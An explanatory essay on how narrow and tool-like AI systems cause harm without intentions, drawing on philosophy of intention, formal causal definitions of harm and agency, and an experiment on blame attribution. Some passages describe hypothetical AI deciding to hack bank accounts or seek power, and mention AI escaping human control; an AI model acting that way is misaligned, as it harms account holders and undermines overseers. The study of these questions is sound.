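# Harm from Narrow and Tool-Like AI: Accident and Misuse Without Machine Intentions

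## What "strong", "weak", "narrow" and "tool-like" mean

Computers run much of the machinery that modern societies depend on. They monitor power grids, steer ships and cars, and trade shares. Some of these systems learned their behaviour from data, while many follow rules that engineers wrote. Most do a single job or a few related ones, and few people think they want anything, but they can still do serious damage. An alarm program that stops working can leave grid operators unaware of a spreading fault, and a wrong position reading can run a ship aground. Trading programs can drive a price down before any trader notices. People can also cause such damage on purpose, by attacking a system or feeding it false information.

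People often discuss this danger under the heading of "weak" or "narrow" artificial intelligence (AI), as opposed to a "strong" AI that may come later. The distinction between "strong" and "weak" is confusing because it combines three questions that can be answered independently: whether the machine has a mind, how wide a range of tasks it can do, and whether it selects its actions for their effects or serves the ends of whoever built or uses it.

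### Mind or no mind

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) for two views of how computers relate to the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying thought because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states, and its program thereby explains how humans understand. Searle did not object to weak AI. His main example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story leaves this out,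 because Schank's group had given it a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle disputes the claim that such a program understands the story by imagining himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. Instructions in English tell him how to respond to incoming symbols with other symbols, purely by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", the instructions "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He adds that nobody has given a reason to think the program is even part of what explains understanding in people.

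Philosophers still dispute this argument, known as the Chinese Room. It matters for harm because it assumes that the man's answers are perfect. Searle sets no limit on what a mindless machine can do, so "weak" in his sense does not mean less capable. If he is right, a machine with no understanding could still run or wreck a refinery.

Searle also thought that the apparent purposes of machines come from people. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, which Searle thought absurd. He suggested that people talk this way because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", and that whatever a computer seems to be thinking about is in the minds of its programmers and users. He called this quality of being about something "intentionality", and explained in a note that it includes beliefs and desires as well as intentions in the everyday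 sense.

Computer scientists later gave the terms slightly different meanings. In the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong one as the claim that machines that do so really think. Most AI researchers, according to the chapter, take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one. Russell and Norvig compare the question to whether submarines swim. English speakers tend to say they don't, but the answer makes no difference to naval engineers. Whether a machine really thinks also makes no difference to the people it harms.

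### General or narrow

Outside philosophy, "strong AI" usually means a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Weak AI" then means narrow AI. Engineers build a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, whether or not it learns. A general system can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specially built it for.

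*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This definition requires only a level of performance, not a mind, so someone could accept that such a system exists and still agree with every step of the Chinese Room argument.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale for an AI system's range, from 0 for a system that can do nothing in any domain to 5 for one that can do every cognitive task humans can. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets a 1. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 2 because driving involves several related tasks, and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3.

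A system that scores low on range can still be highly skilled. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists chess, protein structure prediction and cancer detection in medical images as fields where narrow systems already outperform people. Such systems can also beat powerful general systems in their specialty. The leading systems are general because a program that learns from many domains at once gets better at reasoning by analogy between them.

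A product can be narrow even though the model inside it is general. For example, a firm may use a general model to build a system that only sorts invoices. The model still has abilities that sorting invoices doesn't require. So after an accident, it is worth asking whether "the AI" means the model or the system the firm built.

### Agent or tool

An agent is a system that selects its actions for their effects and would act differently if those effects changed. An instrument, or tool, is something whose effects are best explained by the goals of the people who built or used it. For example, a hammer drives in a nail because a carpenter wants the nail there.

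Industry uses the word "agent" more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and quotes two from leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes that they work without the user. Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool ...", which emphasizes that the model, rather than the programmer, decides the steps. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and "tool" here means a function the model can call, such as web search.

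Neither definition mentions a mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say explicitly that theirs does not require a humanlike mind, because a robot can navigate a room and carry out complex tasks there without beliefs that resemble a person's.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability closely. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Its running example produces five levels of autonomy by changing only the user's role, while the model, tools and environment stay the same. Operating without a user is also not sufficient for agency, since a circuit breaker trips with nobody near it but does not weigh the consequences.

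The boundary between tools and agents is not sharp, though. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that any system with outputs can be described as having some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle is needed to separate meaningful descriptions from trivial ones, and according to the paper, the choice of principle is nearly always arbitrary. The definition of an agent given above relies on one such principle, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A working thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold. If it were rewired so that the same signal started the air conditioning, it would keep sending the signal as the room got colder. Its response does not depend on what that response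 does to the room, so by this test it is a tool, though a looser principle would count it as a very simple agent.

### Where particular systems fall

| System | How it works | Range | Agent or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fixed mechanism | Narrow | Tool, on all but the loosest frame |
| Grid alarm program | Rules that engineers wrote | Narrow | Tool |
| Chess engine | Search through possible moves, often with a learned way of scoring positions | Narrow | Agent, within the game |
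| Self-driving car | Learned models together with written rules | Narrow | Agent, within driving |
| Question-answering model | Learned from large amounts of text | General | Tool, with a caveat |
| General-purpose software agent of 2026 | Learned model with tools and memory | General | Agent |

A chess engine compares the positions that its possible moves lead to and plays the move that scores best. If the scoring were reversed so that checkmate lost, the same search would produce different moves. This dependence on the scoring makes the engine an agent, though it cannot represent anything off the board. A grid alarm program compares measurements with set limits and displays a warning when one exceeds its limit. Its normal operation can be traced to the goals of the engineers who run the grid. When a bug stops the program, the failure doesn't serve the goals of the engineers, the program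 or anyone else.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for real products show that these properties can vary independently. The Waymo car is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores well above it for both autonomy (4 against 2) and efficacy, their term for the power to affect the surroundings (also 4 against 2). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot that could operate a browser and other software, has the same range as ChatGPT-3.5 but more autonomy, more efficacy and more complex goals. Two researchers made these judgements about systems that are now old, and other people might move a score by a point, but the pattern would still hold.

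The caveat in the table concerns question-answering. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent. Researchers call such systems "oracles", which answer questions and pursue no goals of their own. But they point out that a question-answering model that regularly interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose only actions are text. If its goal is to make its predictions come true, it has an incentive to steer users towards questions with predictable answers. So "tool" describes a question-answering model well when its answers don't affect its later inputs, and less well as they begin to do so.

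The bottom row is the newest. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of agentic systems: they persist over time, act autonomously, pursue goals, and work in open environments among people and other software. Each property has precedents, but the combination of all four in one general-purpose system is new. The systems that now get the most attention are both general and agentic, which may be why it is so easy to make the old mistake of assuming that a system that is neither must be harmless.

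A column for whether each system has a mind would have added little to the table, because the answer doesn't help predict which system will cause a blackout. Searle's argument implies that none of the systems would get a mind from its program, while on McCarthy's view even the thermostat would have beliefs.

### The popular worry, and its timetable

In a popular 2013 article for io9, *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, the writer George Dvorsky uses "weak" and "narrow" interchangeably for expert systems that match or exceed people in one area but not in broader ones. He warns that such a system could knock out the electric grid, damage nuclear plants, misdirect autonomous vehicles or cause a global economic collapse. Speed worries him more than power, because the damage might be done before anyone understood what was happening. His main example is high-frequency trading, where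 programs can make hundreds of transactions a second, and the 2010 flash crash in US shares. The point about speed is the strongest in the article, and it depends on none of the three contrasts, because even a very simple program can act faster than the people who are supposed to correct it.

Dvorsky thought the first true AI catastrophe was still several decades off because infrastructure was not yet integrated enough. He expected a highly connected world to be vulnerable to one by the 2040s, "if not sooner". He set no threshold for a catastrophe, so nobody can say whether the first has already happened. But his forecast of when the world would become vulnerable now looks late. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements by 2026 includes a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can blow up in finite time. It also includes the discovery of nearly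 a thousand flaws, with draft patches, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Flaws of that kind let someone with limited access to a machine take it over, and a list of them is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Genewein and colleagues also estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a million dollars today will cost less than a thousand in five years.

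Dvorsky also expected an era of narrow systems to come first, followed by general ones in an explosion of self-improvement. Instead, broadly capable systems are already in use alongside narrow ones, so a grid operator in 2026 has to think about both. He thought a disaster caused by narrow AI could be contained, though only just. A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, gives this some support by arguing that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

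The io9 article is weakest where it treats accident and attack as one subject. Two of its examples are the Morris worm and Stuxnet, both ordinary software with no learning in it. Robert Morris, a Cornell student, wrote the worm. By Dvorsky's account, he wanted to measure the size of the internet in 1988 and ended up disrupting thousands of computers. Stuxnet, which Dvorsky attributes to the United States, got into the software that controlled centrifuges at Iranian nuclear sites. Both programs were mindless, narrow and tool-like, so all three contrasts classify them the same way. They differed in what the people behind them intended, where to intend an outcome is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. This leaves open which harms need no intention in the machine and which need one in a person.

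## What an intention is, and why harm does not need one

Robert Morris wanted to measure the internet and accidentally disrupted it, while whoever built Stuxnet wanted the centrifuges to break. These cases are easy to tell apart, but it is harder to explain the difference or say whether it could ever apply to a machine. Philosophers have given two influential accounts of intention, one based on reasons and the other on plans.

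### Reasons and plans

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. If a man knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made him jump, he has given a cause, and he didn't knock it over intentionally. A killer who explains that the victim killed his father has given a reason, even though he too mentions an earlier event. People can also reject the question by saying that they weren't aware of what they were doing. Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", since it begins with a question one person asks another.

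The same action can fit many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the source. The leaders of a murderous state live in the house, and he hopes that better people will replace them. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household, so his action is intentional under all four descriptions. The pump also clicks out a rhythm, but if he hasn't noticed it, he isn't beating it out intentionally.

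Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) starts with intentions about the future. People decide in advance what they will do, and their plans help them coordinate their own activities over time and with other people's. Bratman argues that intentions are typically parts of such plans, and that they are more than combinations of desires and beliefs because they have to meet a stricter standard. Someone can sensibly want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds, from Bratman's later work, that people tend not to reconsider their intentions and that they use them as starting points for working out how to achieve what they intend.

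On either account, a simple machine has little that could count as an intention. What a grid alarm program displays has causes, but the program has no reasons for displaying it and does not decide in advance what it will do. A software agent that writes a plan, works through it and revises it looks more like one of Bratman's planners, at least from the outside.

### Intending and foreseeing

Suppose the man at the pump has no interest in politics. He knows the water will poison the household, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe doesn't count this as the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional, though she also asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry instead describes the man in a similar case as poisoning the household intentionally, but without intending to.

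Bratman also separates doing something intentionally from intending to do it. He imagines playing two linked video games at once, knowing that the machines will shut down rather than let him hit both targets. If he hits one through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he was trying just as hard to hit the other, and he couldn't rationally have intended to hit both. So the word "intentionally" is an unreliable guide to what someone intended. On either description, the indifferent man at the pump foresees the deaths but doesn't intend them.

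The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard pair of examples involving two bomber pilots. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die. Even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians, only the terror bomber intends the deaths, and many people think this makes his act worse.

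Anscombe used this distinction when she opposed Oxford's decision to give President Truman an honorary degree. In a pamphlet excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder, and that the bombing of Hiroshima was a clear case. She held that a careful attack on munitions factories need not be murder, even if it is certain to kill some innocent people, but that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". So in her view, someone can be guilty of a death they didn't intend.

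### Whether machines have intentions of their own

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who takes this "intentional stance" towards a chess engine predicts its next move by asking what a rational player who wanted to win would do in its position, which is often the most efficient method. In a passage quoted in Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett concludes that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems", whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts.

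Searle would not accept successful prediction as enough. He holds that intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of the brain, and that a machine would need equal causal powers to have it, which a program alone cannot provide. In his later book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he contrasts the "intrinsic intentionality" of minds with the "derived intentionality" of language, which depends on minds for its meaning. That contrast concerns words, but it fits his earlier view that tools extend the purposes of their users. A ship's route planner would aim at the harbour only in a derived sense, through the purposes of the people using it.

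Observing a chess engine's moves could not settle this dispute, since both philosophers can accept the same predictions. But Dennett's definition seems to let in too much. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, applies it to a thermostat that has just closed its switch. On this reading, the thermostat noticed that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted to warm it to that temperature and believed that closing the switch would do so. Bennett discusses a "unity condition", on which talk of beliefs and desires should reveal a pattern that a mechanical description misses. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and a mechanical description would miss that these are all ways of getting food. A thermostat has only one cue and one response, so a mechanical description of it misses nothing.

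### A test based on choices

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way they can apply without first settling what a mind is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the rough idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. In their first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good.

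For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway. So he intends the payment, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

The same test works on a delivery robot that loses a point for each minute it takes. It can cross a flower bed and arrive in 8 minutes or take the road and arrive in 12, so it crosses the bed and ruins it. To test whether it intends the damage, suppose the bed will be ruined whichever route it takes. The robot still crosses, because it loses 8 points that way and 12 by the road. It would also cross if the bed were somehow safe on either route. The damage makes no difference to its choice and is therefore a side effect. But if the robot were sure to arrive in 8 minutes by either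 route, the road would be just as good, so it intends to arrive early.

The damage becomes a means if the robot gains something by it. Suppose its operator also sells plants, a ruined bed leads to an order worth 6 points, and mud makes the crossing take 14 minutes. The robot still crosses, because crossing scores −8 (−14 + 6) and the road scores −12. But if the bed were going to be ruined anyway, the order would come in whichever route the robot took, and the road would score −6 (−12 + 6). The robot would then take the road, so when it crosses to get the order, it intends the damage as a means.

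The simple test fails when the robot has two sufficient reasons. On dry ground, the plant seller's robot scores −2 by crossing. If the damage were guaranteed, taking the road would still be worse, at −6, so the test wrongly classifies the damage as a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example, in which a man called Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead and would plant it to kill either one alone. If one were sure to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death.

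Their solution is to hold several outcomes fixed together. An agent that does *a* intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if, for some alternative *a′*:

expected score of *a* ≤ expected score of *a′*, with *Y* held at the values that *a* would produce

and no smaller part of *Y* is enough. This last condition keeps side effects out of the set. On dry ground, guaranteeing both the damage and the 8-minute arrival brings the road up to −2, level with crossing, and neither guarantee does so alone. The robot therefore intends both.

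| Robot | Across the bed | By road | By road, with the bed ruined anyway | The damage is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only time counts; crossing takes 8 minutes | −8 | −12 | −12 | A side effect |
| A ruined bed earns 6 points; crossing takes 14 minutes | −8 | −12 | −6 | A means |
| A ruined bed earns 6 points; crossing takes 8 minutes | −2 | −12 | −6 | A means, alongside the aim of arriving early |

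Ward and colleagues correct another problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user keeps watching, even if the user has fallen asleep with the app on. If sleep were the best possible outcome for the algorithm, the earlier definition would imply that it intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the watching it actually causes. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm intends the watching it causes and not the sleep. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. A robot whose model contains no flower beds therefore can't intend to ruin one, or even foresee doing so. Many narrow systems do this kind of damage, to things they can't represent.

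The test's result depends heavily on how someone draws the model. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one man. The bystander would pull the lever even if the man were going to survive, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate variables, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If it treats them as one variable, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right. This is a serious practical limitation, because a plant seller's lawyer could argue that the robot intended to flatten the flowers but not to ruin them.

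### How something without intentions causes harm

All three robots leave the owner of the flower bed equally badly off, although only two of them intend the damage. The general argument goes as follows:

1. To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would be under some relevant alternative.
2. Making someone worse off requires only that their being worse off depends causally on what happened, in the right way.
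3. A system without intentions can stand in that causal relation.
4. So a system without intentions can harm someone.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the first two premises precise. Under its definition, an event harms a person if it meets two conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default level of wellbeing, and the event, rather than some alternative, must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. Neither condition requires an intention. In one of the paper's examples, which involves no action, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The heart attack harms him, although a heart attack has no intentions.

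This example also explains why the second premise says "in the right way". Without the heart attack, Batman would still have died, so his death doesn't depend on it in the simplest sense. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets us hold some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause.

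The default separates harming people from merely failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman hasn't harmed him unless Robin had good reason to expect the clubs. A waiter in the United States normally expects a tip, so a customer who leaves none may harm him, while the same customer in much of Europe would not. People can disagree about such defaults, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength of their definition. Others have given up on the concept of harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it. But the default is rarely in doubt for a blackout or a shipwreck, since people expect the lights to stay on and the ship to stay afloat.

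In a harder example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its human driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence instead and injures Bob. Beckers and colleagues assign a value of 1 to Bob being unhurt, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the collision. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what options the car had and what each would have led to, and neither needs to know whether the car intended anything.

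Someone could still reject the third premise by reserving the word "harm" for what agents do. But then floods and heart attacks wouldn't harm anyone either, and people would need another word for the injuries and deaths they cause. The conclusion is modest, since it applies to falling rocks as much as to software, but it shows that a system can be dangerous without wanting anything.

### The tool as a background condition

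The slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" suggests the objection that a tool might be only a background condition for harm, while the person who uses it is the real cause. Similarly, a fire needs oxygen, but investigators don't usually name oxygen as the cause. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to pick out free and deliberate human actions as causes.

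This objection is strongest for misuse, where someone deliberately uses the tool to do harm. An accident may involve no such act. Even in misuse, emphasizing one cause does not remove the others. Experiments by Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, suggest that ordinary people see this too.

Participants from the United Kingdom and the United States read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. One study compared three versions of the story, with 52 to 56 people reading each. (These group sizes add up to slightly more than the 159 people recruited, which looks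 like a reporting error.)

| Version of the story | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: the user tells the AI to hack the accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Misalignment: the user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Misalignment: the AI seeks power and chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

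In the misuse story, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, as the objection predicts, but they still gave the AI 62 out of 100, which is high for a background condition. They also thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22). So they saw the harm as depending on both, even though they put most of the blame on the user.

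The results for misalignment are harder to interpret. From the first story to the second, the AI gains the freedom to choose its methods and the user stops doing anything wrong, so either change could explain the shift in ratings. The AI's ratings hardly differ between the last two stories, even though it has far more autonomy in the last one. An earlier study of the middle story alone, with 50 participants, gave a similar result for causality, with ratings of 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user.

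Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, the person scored about 84 for causality and the AI about 56. A human giving the same order to an AI had scored 82. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing a human as free to refuse and an AI as much less free.

Another study added a developer who had either ignored a warning from safety tests or skipped the tests altogether. Participants gave the developer about 78 for causality in the misuse story and about 82 when the AI chose to hack. The AI's ratings changed little, but the user's fell, mainly when the user had only asked for money. A final study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate module that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the module scored 78.4, the model 68.7 and the user only 25.0, about half the user's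 score when the AI was a single system, even though the user had done nothing different. Ratings like these seem to depend partly on how many other candidates are in the story, so they are poor measurements of causation. They also all concern one fictional crime and a general-purpose AI, and people may think differently about an alarm program or an autopilot.

The slogan is more persuasive about blame. Neither a gun nor an alarm program can be at fault, but the people behind a tool can be, even if they didn't intend harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that doesn't depend on intention. It measures how much more likely a person's action made the outcome than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative required a sacrifice. Suppose six people will die unless someone pulls a lever, and pulling it would cut the sixth person's risk of death to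 0.2 without helping the other five. If pulling it requires no sacrifice, someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the others.

The probabilities need not be the ones the person had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and argue for using the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them. The same reasoning applies to a company that releases a program without testing it.

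### Software that pursues goals

Another objection is that a lot of software has intentions, at least in a functional sense. A chess engine works towards checkmate, and a route planner towards a destination. On this view, discussing "harm without machine intentions" is misleading because the machines that matter have intentions.

Ward and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They adapt their definition so that an observer can apply it without knowing the system's goals. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They apply this test to published results on programs that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, where it would have looked as though it intended to get the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it,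 it kept running to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

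Another result is less convincing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named it, or the new wording may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. These demonstrations are a few exchanges with an old model, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how well language models fit their assumptions.

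Still, it seems reasonable to grant that some software has intentions in this functional sense. But the argument about harm requires only one harmful system without them, such as a grid alarm program. Even if a blackout became inevitable, the program would go on comparing measurements with limits and displaying the same warnings.

Goal-seeking software can also cause harm that is not part of its goal. The robot that counts only minutes intends to arrive early, and ruins the flower bed on the way. Knowing which outcomes a system aims at still helps with prevention. The plant seller's robot on muddy ground will take the road once its operator removes the 6-point reward. The robot that counts only minutes has no such reward, so its operator has to penalize the damage, and any penalty above 4 points will send it by road.

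## Agent and instrument: how to tell them apart

The delivery robot is an agent because a penalty can change its route, while a grid alarm program is an instrument because no penalty would change what it displays. Researchers have proposed several other tests, which classify some simple machines differently.

The proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same three systems: a thermostat, the grid alarm program, and an imaginary heating controller for an office building. The alarm program follows rules that engineers wrote. Engineers trained the heating controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that lead to higher scores. The controller's score rises when the rooms are warm and falls when it uses energy. After training, the engineers freeze its settings and install it.

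### Would it act differently?

The definition of an agent used so far closely follows the one in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). An agent, in that paper, is something that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

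Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four.

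The method can also identify the mouse's goal. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If experimenters cut that connection, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position is a means and the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like these correctly identify a system's decisions and goals.

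They prefer this test to an earlier one by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who counted a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. A system that makes a single yes-or-no decision already has a short description, which no objective could shorten. The earlier test is also based only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

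Thermostats fail this test, as the earlier example of rewiring showed. But if the designers had known that the signal would start the air conditioning, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, most systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents only when taken together with their training process, since they would behave differently only after retraining. The heating controller and the alarm program are therefore not agents, but the system that trained the controller and the people who wrote the program are.

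Simple systems get much of their apparent purpose from whatever made them. People designed the thermostat and can explain their choices. People also choose the score used to train the heating controller, but an algorithm determines much of how it behaves. Suppose the score depends on a single sensor next to a radiator. Training may then produce a controller that keeps that corner warm and leaves the rest of the office cold. No engineer wanted this, so it is awkward to explain the result by the engineers' goals, as one would with an instrument. But the controller doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent either. To understand why the office is cold, the engineers need to look at the score.

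A learned system can pass the test by itself if it can adapt while in use. If the engineers had trained the controller in many buildings, including some with miswired heaters, it might detect from the temperature readings that a heater was cooling the room and switch it off. Knowing that a system learned its behaviour is therefore not enough to tell whether it is an agent.

The conclusion also depends on which parts of a system the investigator includes. Many learning systems contain an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Because the actor follows the critic's estimates, someone might model only the critic as an agent. Kenton and colleagues show that this leads to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, when the two parts together are.

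A recommendation system is a more practical example. To stop such systems from nudging people towards extreme views, some researchers proposed rewarding the systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. But engineers usually build such a model from past clicks, so if people responded to recommendations differently, the model's predictions would change and so would the system's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers had tried to remove the incentive to do so.

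### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
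- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

Someone using a search engine to review the literature on a subject has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the subject.

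The thermostat affects the room directly and counts as fairly goal-directed, since it acts like something designed to keep a room at a set temperature. But its designers fixed its method completely, and it doesn't plan. The alarm program scores low on all four, because the operators decide what to do about each warning. The heating controller scores higher. Nobody specified which valves it should open or when, and if its training rewarded warmth over the whole day, it may start heating at five in the morning for staff who arrive at nine.

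Chan and colleagues also think that a system can run for a long time without a human operator and still lack agency. Their example is factory robots, many of which stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. This understates the robots' effects, because they can injure workers who get in their way. But an injury wouldn't make the robot an agent, so how far a machine's effects spread is a poor guide to its agency.

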